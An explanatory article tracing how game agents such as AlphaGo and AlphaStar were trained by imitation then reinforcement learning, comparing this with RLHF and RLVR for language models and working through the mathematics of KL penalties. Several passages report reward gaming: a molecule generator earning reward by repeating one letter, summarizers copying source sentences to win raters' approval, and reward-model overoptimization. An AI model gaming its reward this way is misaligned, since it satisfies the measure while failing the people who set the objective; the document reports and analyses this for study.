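# Game Agents Trained by Imitation and Then Reinforcement as Precursors of Language Model Post-Training

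## The two training recipes side by side

The AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in two steps. A neural network first learned to copy the moves of strong human players, then learned to win by playing against earlier versions of itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in a similar sequence. They first learn to predict human writing, and later training pushes them toward answers that earn a high score.

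Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) write in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that the dominant way of training language models "closely mirrors AlphaGo's methodology". AlphaGo is a precursor in the sense that it was also trained first to imitate recorded human behavior and then, starting from the imitator, by reinforcement learning. Whether the people who built language models got the idea from Go is a separate question that needs historical evidence, since two fields can arrive at the same method independently. The comparison is with the 2016 version of AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed no expert games, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

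### The common vocabulary

A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action. A Go policy takes a board position and gives a probability to each legal move. A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) formalize this correspondence in *RLHF Deciphered*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), whereas the LLaMA language models choose among 32,000 tokens at every step.

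Behavior cloning means training a policy to predict what humans did in recorded examples. For Go, an example is a position from an expert's game and the move the expert played. For text, it is a passage from a web page and the word that came next.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial, making actions that led to higher reward more likely. After a game of Go, the winner's moves become more probable. With a language model, the tokens in a sampled answer become more probable when that answer scores above others to the same question. The reward is a number. AlphaGo received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every move before the end. A language model working on arithmetic might get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

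In self-play, an agent trains on games against copies or past versions of itself, as AlphaGo did. Language model training has an equivalent, though it is less standard. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a challenger that writes tasks and a solver that answers them.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, meaning the fixed, imitation-trained policy that later training stays close to, it is

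$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

and it equals zero when the two agree. Suppose a Go policy cloned from humans splits evenly between two moves, and training shifts it to 90% on one of them: the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Or suppose a language model comes to open every answer with the same word, one that the reference policy chose a tenth of the time. The divergence at that token is log 10, or about 2.3.

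KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Chaudhari and colleagues show that training a model to predict text amounts to minimizing the divergence of the *text* from the *model*, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything people write. A KL penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the reference policy, usually uses the opposite order. It penalizes the policy for doing things the reference would rarely do, and penalizes it less for no longer doing things the reference does.

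### AlphaGo's three stages

In the first stage, behavior cloning, Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human move in about 30 million positions. The positions came from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, an online club, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan (strong amateurs and upward). A large version of the network, which averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, predicted 57.0% of expert moves on held-out positions. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. The smaller, faster version that AlphaGo used in matches reached 55.4%. This stage took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

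For the second stage they copied the network's weights and went on training by self-play. The opponent in each batch of games was a randomly chosen earlier version of the policy, because a policy that trains only against its current self can overfit to that one opponent. The update is easiest to understand next to the one from the first stage. Behavior cloning nudges the weights in the direction

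$$\frac{\partial \log p(a\mid s)}{\partial \text{weights}}$$

for each human move *a* in position *s*. The RL update uses the same expression for the network's own moves and multiplies it by the result of the game, +1 or −1. In effect the network clones its own moves from games it won and un-clones its moves from games it lost. Silver and colleagues describe the purpose as turning the policy toward winning and away from mere predictive accuracy, and the new network did beat the cloned one in most of their games.

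The second update has no KL penalty tying the agent to the human policy, so human play affects the agent only through its starting weights. When Han and colleagues trained AlphaGo-style agents on a small 9×9 board, they had to add a KL term to reproduce language-model practice. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II, did have a KL penalty. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes penalizing the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation-trained policy.

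The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and predicts who will win. When trained on complete human games, the network memorized outcomes, because neighboring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then had the RL policy play 30 million separate games and trained the network on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

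The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui combined these parts. It chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that explores likely continuations of a game and averages their estimated values. Half of each estimate came from the value network and half from a quick playout to the end of the game by a small, fast policy. The network from the first stage proposed which moves to explore. Silver and colleagues found that it worked better in the search than the stronger RL policy. They presume this is because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while RL settles on a single best one. The RL policy's contribution to the final system was the games used to train the value network.

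### The language-model sequence

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes their training, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as the canonical recipe.

The language model recipe begins with pretraining, in which a model (here GPT-3) learns to predict the next token across a broad collection of Internet text. This is behavior cloning on a huge scale, and the behavior it clones is writing in general. Lambert illustrates the limits with a pretrained model that, given a question about the capital of France, may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since people write lists of quiz questions. Ouyang and colleagues object that next-token prediction is a different objective from the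 one the builders care about, and the AlphaGo paper makes the same objection to move prediction.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model further on example answers written by about 40 contractors. The dataset has about 13,000 prompts. This is still imitation, but the model now imitates people doing the specific job it is meant to do.

The third step has no counterpart in AlphaGo because the rules of Go determine who won. No such rules define a helpful answer, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. They then fitted a reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of human judges, to the rankings. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer over the other, so an answer scoring one point higher should win about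 73% of comparisons. Unlike Go results, the human judgments were noisy. The judges agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of judges whose rankings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

Last comes reinforcement learning against that score, on 31,000 further prompts. The model receives a prompt, writes one response, gets a reward, and the episode ends. With x for the prompt and y for the response, the training maximizes

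$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the penalty strength (β in Ouyang and colleagues' notation). Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is exactly the KL divergence from the SFT model, which serves as the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues give the reason for the penalty as overoptimization, which means pushing a stand-in reward so far that the objective it stands for gets worse. InstructGPT also had a second tie to human data. During RL it kept taking some ordinary pretraining steps, because RL alone had cost it performance on standard language benchmarks. The whole arrangement goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

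A later variant, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not use a learned judge. According to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter in the web edition of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, training proceeds much as in RLHF, but a scoring function gives a positive reward when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The name dates from the Allen Institute for AI's 2024 work on Tülu 3, which applied RLVR to about 10,000 prompts after SFT and preference training. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made RLVR the main part of training for its model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on more than 100,000 worked solutions sampled from an earlier RL-trained model, ran RLVR until the gains leveled off, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 selected outputs, and finished with a mixture of checkable problems and reward models.

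AlphaGo and DeepSeek both used about a twentieth as much compute for RL as for the training that came before it. AlphaGo's RL stage took one day and its imitation stage took three weeks, on the same number of GPUs (leaving out the value network's week). By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for RL and 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. The similarity is presumably a coincidence, and it may not hold for newer models, since Lambert reports that RL takes a growing share of the compute. Some 2026 recipes also put imitation at the end. Developers train several specialist models with RL, then train one final model to match the specialists' outputs.

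### Matching the parts

| Part | AlphaGo | AlphaStar | RLHF (InstructGPT) | RLVR (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 30 million positions from online games | 971,000 game replays | Internet text; example answers; rankings of outputs | Mainly the text used in pretraining |
| Imitation step | Cloning of expert moves | Cloning of replays, then of 16,000 winning games | Pretraining, then SFT | Pretraining, then SFT on model-written solutions |
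| Source of reward | Win or loss | Win or loss, plus bonuses for following human strategies | Reward model | Automatic check of the answer; reward models added late |
| Reference policy | None | Imitation-trained policy | SFT model | The model before RL, where the recipe keeps a KL penalty |
| Opponent or environment | Earlier versions of itself | A league of current and past agents | A prompt, one response, a score | A problem, one response, a check |
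| Finally deployed | Search guided by the imitation policy, value network and fast playouts | The policy after RL | The policy after RL | The policy after further SFT and RL |

AlphaStar's training is closer to that of language models than AlphaGo's is, partly because of the penalty. Vinyals and colleagues also split the imitation stage in two. After cloning replays from the top 22% of players, they fine-tuned the policy on a much smaller set of games won by very highly rated players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96% before any RL. SFT has the same place in the language-model recipe, where training on a small, selected set of good examples follows pretraining on a large, mixed one. AlphaStar also played without search, unlike AlphaGo.

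The value network takes a position from an unfinished game and returns one number, a forecast of the true result. The reward model also returns one number, for a piece of text, but that number defines the result. For forecasting, InstructGPT has a separate value function, which starts with a copy of the reward model's weights and is used only in training.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected in particular to the comparison in the reward row. In an August 2024 post that Simon Willison excerpted on his blog, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what looks good to people. The news site The Decoder relayed his thought experiment about an AlphaGo built with RLHF. People would have compared perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions and chosen the ones they liked better, and the program would then have learned to play for high scores from a model of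 those preferences. Karpathy was writing before RLVR had spread, and automatic checks for mathematics or code now provide a reward much closer to winning a game. His objection still holds for summarizing an article, one of his examples.

The standard recipes differ most plainly in the opponent row, since neither RLHF nor RLVR uses an opponent. Some experiments add one. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), a language model plays a word game between an attacker and a defender. It first learns to imitate the winning side's moves from games that GPT-4 played, with a KL term that keeps it near its initial checkpoint, and then improves by self-play. This is nearly AlphaStar's design applied to text, except that the model imitates another language model.

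## Where the recipe came from and how it reached language models

RLHF borrowed from work on games, but mainly on Atari rather than Go or StarCraft. According to the citations in the original RLHF papers, the learned reward came from experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, and the KL penalty came from a program that wrote melodies. Researchers were already training text models by imitation and then reinforcement in 2015, the year before DeepMind published AlphaGo.

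### The line in games

The next landmark after AlphaGo in 2016 was AlphaStar, which DeepMind announced in January 2019, a month after it beat the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Imitation alone had brought the agent to roughly the level of a mid-ranked ("gold") human player. Fourteen days of league play then brought it to professional strength.

In the January announcement, DeepMind mentioned "policy distillation", a general term for training one network to match another's outputs, but did not explain how the agent stayed close to human play. It described the KL penalty in the full paper in October 2019, almost three years after the penalty had appeared in print in work on generating sequences.

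### The line in sequence generation

In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained a translation model to predict the next word and then gradually mixed in RL, with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, as the reward. Other groups did much the same for translation and dialogue in 2016. They pretrained their models because RL from scratch rarely makes progress. But *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that RL in these systems overwrote the pretrained policy, which is a problem when the reward captures only part of what the designer wants.

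Jaques and colleagues trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its output was dull, with 63% of notes falling in stretches of excessive repetition. To fix this, they rewarded the network for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating motifs. Because these rules don't fully capture what makes music good, the researchers also kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network as the reference policy and trained the new network with a KL penalty for diverging from it. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory that uses such penalties, but applying it to a pretrained neural network was new.

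Excessive repetition fell to almost zero, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 6% to around 70%. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone, with no penalty. The imitation-only network gave the rules-only network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for random choices among the 38 available actions. The penalized networks stayed closer to the song data. Listeners on a crowdsourcing site preferred the penalized networks' melodies to those of the imitation-only network, but the listening test seems to have left out the rules-only network, so it provides little evidence on whether the penalty itself improved the music.

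A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, gave a weaker result. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the network drifted toward simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The network had also learned to collect reward by repeating a single letter. The experimenters added a penalty for this by hand, but it did not prevent either problem.

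In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues dealt with tasks that, unlike music theory, have no rules anyone can write down. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between examples of behavior and ran RL against it in Atari games and simulated robots. In 2018 Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added imitation learning as a first stage, again in Atari, to make the preference learning more efficient. Imitation, a reward model and RL were therefore combined in a game before the combination reached language models.

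### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They took the human comparisons from Christiano and colleagues and the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues. They added a pretrained language model, which they used as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, reasoning that judging text requires understanding it. The penalty preserved fluency. It also had a purpose it had not had in the earlier work on music, which was to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model had been trained on, where its scores were still reliable.

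In two of their four tasks, the model had to continue a book excerpt in a particular style, cheerful in one and vividly descriptive in the other. About 5,000 human choices, each picking the best of four continuations, were enough to train the model. Raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of their output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues treated this as a warning sign. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater who sees that a summary is copied can quickly be confident that it is accurate. Raters also preferred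 a baseline that copied the first three sentences over the trained model.

Supervised training on human examples, a stage of the later recipe, was still optional. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on human-written summaries before RL, it copied less and scored better on an automatic overlap measure, but raters preferred the version trained with RL straight from the pretrained model, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts. The supervised version paraphrased badly and often swapped names. Only 11 of its 30 hand-checked Reddit summaries were accurate, against 26 of 30 for the other version, which copied more. AlphaGo-style cloning of expert examples before RL therefore did worse than RL alone, at least with these raters and this model size.

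Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for their mixed results. In their main setup, they had collected labels continuously while the policy trained, which made it hard to catch careless raters in time, so they recommended collecting labels in batches. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarization in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), again training a reward model and then using RL. They asked raters to compare two summaries instead of choosing among four, and worked closely with the raters throughout. Their researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but the two figures can't be compared directly because guessing gives 25% agreement when choosing among four summaries and 50% when comparing two.

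InstructGPT followed in 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows these two papers. They kept the pairwise reward model, the RL algorithm, the penalty and the close contact with raters. They expanded the tasks from a few fixed ones to almost anything customers typed into OpenAI's public test interface, 96% of it in English. Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which had lost in Ziegler's human comparisons, became a standard first step. The penalty now used the fine-tuned model as its reference, whereas Ziegler's main summarization runs had used the pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues also added pretraining steps during RL.

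### Citations between the two lines

Neither the paper by Ziegler and colleagues nor the InstructGPT paper cites AlphaGo or AlphaStar. Jaques and colleagues, who wrote after AlphaGo, do not cite it either. They trace their method to KL control and earlier work on text. The InstructGPT paper traces RLHF to work on simulated robots and Atari games. It cites one DeepMind board-game paper, on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess and shogi without human games. It cites that paper only as an example of expert iteration, in which a policy learns to imitate the output of its own search, and lists expert iteration as a method others might try.

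A missing citation is weak evidence that a work had no influence. AlphaGo was probably the best-known RL result of 2016, and it is hard to believe that any of these researchers had not read about it. The two lines of research also shared people. Jaques and colleagues thank Timothy Lillicrap for discussions of RL and control theory, and Tobias Pohlen co-wrote the 2018 Atari work that put imitation before preference learning. DeepMind lists both men on the AlphaStar team.

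The two fields seem much more likely to have arrived at the recipe independently than to have copied it. Ranzato and colleagues had the two-stage recipe in 2015. Ziegler and colleagues published their penalty a month before the AlphaStar paper described one, and they credit it to Jaques and colleagues. Each part of RLHF therefore has a documented origin outside Go and StarCraft, and AlphaGo explains little beyond a general confidence that the approach could work. Both fields also had the same reason to start from imitation, because a policy acting at random almost never does anything worth rewarding.

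### What people expected in 2019

The RL researcher Alex Irpan wrote one of the more detailed outside reactions to AlphaStar in February 2019, before the full paper existed. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, he wrote that imitation had surprised him more than RL had. An agent trained by behavior cloning makes small errors, which lead it into situations the experts rarely met, where it makes bigger errors. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, so a game with ten times as many decisions can produce a hundred times the error. Go has at most 200 to 250 moves and StarCraft has thousands of decision points, so Irpan had not expected imitation to work in StarCraft at all. He guessed that it worked because the replays came from players of every skill level and included plenty of mistakes and recoveries from them, which a clone can learn.

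He saw few reasons to give up a good starting policy, except as a deliberate research challenge. He also thought that RL projects tend either to fail completely or, with enough computation, to become very good. The first AlphaStar win over a professional took almost three years of research, and the win over the stronger MaNa took another seven days of training. On this view, imitation is valuable mainly for getting an agent past the point where RL does nothing.

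In 2016 Irpan guessed that beating a StarCraft professional would take five to ten years, and it took just under three. In 2019 he predicted that within a year AlphaStar would beat any professional, in any matchup and on any map, if the only new restriction was that it had to move the camera as people do. With a cap on bursts of rapid actions, he thought this less likely, but still more likely than not. That October DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the top rank of the public ladder, which was impressive but short of his forecast.

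He made no prediction about language. DeepMind did name language modelling and translation as areas that might benefit from AlphaStar, but it was referring to the network architecture, which could handle very long sequences, and not to training by imitation and then RL. The people who did foresee a role for RL in language were already using it there. Ziegler and colleagues argued that supervised training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that long dialogues make drift away from the training data more likely. This is essentially Irpan's point about compounding errors. They hoped that trained language models would eventually help people supervise AI systems, for instance by debating one another, but thought the models of the time were unlikely to be ready for that in full generality.

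### From language models back to games

By 2024 researchers were also applying language model training methods to game agents. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the InstructGPT sequence to a character in *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four console game. When they describe earlier work, they give AlphaGo and AlphaStar as examples of imitation followed by RL, and separately trace RLHF to Christiano and colleagues.

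The task covered only the first ten seconds or so of a match, when a player runs across an island to one of three jump pads. Human players use all three. The aim was to train an agent that always goes to one chosen pad, seeing only the screen and acting through the controller's buttons and joysticks.

- Pretraining: a 103-million-parameter transformer learned to predict players' controller inputs from 9,875 hours of recorded play. It reached some pad in 56% of attempts. An agent acting at random never did.
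- Supervised fine-tuning: 300 selected runs, 100 to each pad, raised this to 89%. An agent trained on those runs without pretraining failed about twice as often as the pretrained one.
- Reward model: built on the agent's internal representations, it predicted more than 90% of held-out comparisons between the agent's attempts after training on only about 100.
- Reinforcement learning: 9,600 attempts, about a day of play. Jelley and colleagues tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because they were updating only the network's last layer, which limits how far the policy can move.

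The agent learned to go left reliably. Going right should have been equally hard, but after the same training it succeeded only about 40% of the time. Only 1% of the fine-tuned policy's successful runs to the right-hand pad had begun at the starting points on the right, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce from those points. Starting RL from the pretrained agent removed much of the asymmetry but lowered the final success rate. An extra imitation step worked best. Jelley and colleagues scored the agent's attempts with the reward model, trained the agent to imitate the top 20%, and then ran RL. The agent then learned to go right with the same amount of training.

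The 300 examples had made the agent more competent but less varied, and the loss of variety held RL back. Language-model developers face the same risk when they fine-tune on a small set of approved answers. The experiment is a limited test of learning from people, because the "preferences" came from a rule rather than human judges. The rule ranked attempts by which pad the agent reached and how quickly, and a designer with access to it could have used it directly as the reward. Jelley and colleagues chose synthetic preferences to measure the effect of the number of comparisons cleanly, and they acknowledge that a real game designer's judgments would be noisier.

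## The penalty for departing from human behavior

The *Bleeding Edge* agent was trained without a KL penalty, but RL changed only the last layer of its network. When RL can change every layer, a policy can move far from the human behavior it started with. The penalties in AlphaStar, InstructGPT and the melody network were meant to limit this. The penalized problem has an exact solution, which explains most of what the penalty does in practice.

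### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose a policy π has to choose one option y from a list, and each option has a reward r(y). An option could be a move in a game or a complete response to a prompt. The objective is the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

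If λ is zero, the best policy always picks the option with the highest reward. If λ is enormous, the best policy is the reference policy itself. In between, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Each option's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), then divided by the sum of these products over all options so that the probabilities add up to one.

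The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives log π_ref(y) = log π\*(y) + log Z − r(y)/λ. Substituting this into the objective cancels the expected reward and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this result, as does Lambert's post-training course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy toward a fixed target.

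For example, suppose the reference policy gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to 1.75, and dividing by 1.75 gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Other values of λ work the same way:

| Policy | Option 1 (reward 0) | Option 2 (reward 1) | Option 3 (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL divergence from reference |
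|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best at λ = 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.007 |
| Best at λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Best at λ = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.5 |
| Best with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |

With λ = 5 the policy hardly changes, and it still picks the worst option most of the time. With λ = 0.25 it picks the best option nine times out of ten. An additional unit of divergence is worthwhile only if it adds at least λ units of reward. Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, and values of λ from two projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

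The formula multiplies by the reference probability, so an option with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The objective leads to the same result, because log(π/π_ref) becomes infinite as soon as the policy gives such an option any probability. The output layer of a neural network doesn't normally produce exact zeros, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. An option with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about 14λ higher to become as likely as an option that the reference policy almost always picks. Sampling is a second obstacle to learning rare options, because RL can reinforce only what the policy tries.

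For a language model, the option y is the whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties applied to each token add up to the penalty on the whole response. In games, the reward comes later and depends on the opponent. Against a fixed opponent, the formula still holds for each move if r(y) is the expected total of penalized reward after that move. In self-play the opponent keeps changing, so the target policy changes too.

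Real training often stops before it reaches the policy the formula describes. Ziegler and colleagues compared the formula with real training in a case where they knew the reward exactly, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to reward cheerful text. They estimated the best possible policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by e^(r/λ). After two million episodes of RL, their trained policy still earned well below the best reward available at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of that gap.

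### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence to get an updated belief, or posterior. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/λ) is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With λ = 1, the best policy samples from the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. One could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and keeping each text with a probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive.

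In the three-option example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged and gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1 that the options are acceptable. Multiplying these by the priors and renormalizing gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, as before. Setting λ to 0.25 raises each probability of acceptability to the fourth power, which is like requiring four independent judges to approve the option.

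Korbak and colleagues argue that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They treat the penalty as part of the goal because a language model should produce a range of text. They also note that methods that minimize a divergence without RL work well, whereas RL without the penalty degenerates, and they conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

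The argument is convincing for open-ended conversation, but much less so for Go, where one good move per position is enough. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that someone might want only the best translation or summary, but they argue that a full range of outputs is still useful there, for instance to measure the model's uncertainty. StarCraft differs from Go because an opponent can prepare for a player who always does the same thing.

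They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing λ and does not yet explain the finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give a square root in the special case where the reference model's scores on a prompt follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is σ, the largest possible gain at a divergence of D is σ√(2D), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. But this describes the best available policies, and the policies RL produces during training may not be among them.

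### The two directions of KL divergence

Two examples show how much the order of the two policies in the divergence matters. Both depart from a reference policy that gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A "narrow" policy gives option 1 a probability of 0.998 and each of the others 0.001. A "new habit" policy moves half the probability of options 1 and 2 to option 3, which results in 0.35, 0.125 and 0.525.

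| Policy | Reverse KL: D(π‖π_ref) | Forward KL: D(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| New habit | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The usual penalty is reverse KL, which averages over what the trained policy does. It therefore penalizes picking up behavior that is rare under the reference policy more than dropping behavior that is common under it. Forward KL, which imitation learning minimizes, averages over what the reference policy does and has the opposite emphasis. RLHF uses reverse KL partly for convenience, since RL already generates samples from the trained policy and the only extra step is to score them under the reference model.

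The choice between reverse and forward KL affects how human-like the policy remains. In the three-option example, a policy could give up options 2 and 3 entirely for a penalty of only 0.36λ under reverse KL. So reverse KL, the usual penalty, is good at stopping a language model from writing things that people wouldn't write, but much worse at making it keep writing all the things that people do. Under forward KL, the penalty for giving up those options would be infinite, but options that the reference policy never picks would no longer be ruled out.

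Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's penalty only as a KL divergence "between" the imitation-trained policy and the current one, without specifying its direction. Forward KL would have better suited one of their aims, keeping a variety of human strategies.

### What the penalty is for

AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human behavior helped with exploration. It wasn't needed to guard against a flawed reward, because AlphaStar was rewarded for winning, which was the true objective. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it plays worse at first, so RL pushes it away from them before it can learn to use them well. It is very unlikely to stumble on the right sequence of actions, which runs over thousands of steps. The imitation-trained policy could build every unit in the game, and staying close to it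 throughout RL kept such strategies in use. DeepMind also trained some agents specifically to beat the main ones, and regularly reset these opponents to the imitation-trained weights so that each new search for a weakness began from human play.

InstructGPT's penalty has the same form, but Ouyang and colleagues apply it at every token to counter overoptimization of the reward model. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a reward is deserved or mistaken, so it limits how far the policy will shift to gain any reward but doesn't correct the reward.

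Ziegler and colleagues give the clearer account of how the penalty preserves fluency. In their style tasks, they asked raters to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They describe the penalty as part of the task definition, because a reward for cheerfulness doesn't measure whether a continuation follows from the excerpt. They also say that it acts as an entropy bonus, meaning a reward for staying random. Splitting the logarithm in the KL term into two parts shows why. The first part rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many options, and the second rewards it for choosing options that are likely under the reference model.

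In game agents, the penalty also serves to prevent forgetting. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft by imitating online videos, then trained it further with RL. When they removed the KL penalty from the RL stage, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes and the agent obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables. They think it lost later skills, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, while RL was still reinforcing the first ones.

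### Choosing λ

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let λ vary, using the rule

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

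λ grows when the policy has drifted too far from human behavior, which pulls the policy back, and shrinks when the policy has stayed too close. The clipping limits each adjustment to 2%, so λ needs about 35 updates to double. In the three-option example, a controller with a target of 0.25 would settle at λ = 1.

The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms). The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets allowed an average of about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. When Ziegler and colleagues loosened the limit in the experiment with the review classifier, reward rose and the text became less natural.

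For summarization they kept λ fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own output. If one summary scores one standard deviation above another, then at λ = 0.03 the formula raises its odds relative to the other by a factor of e^33, or roughly 10^14. Spread over a 75-token summary, that is about 0.44 nats per token, similar to the budget for cheerful text.

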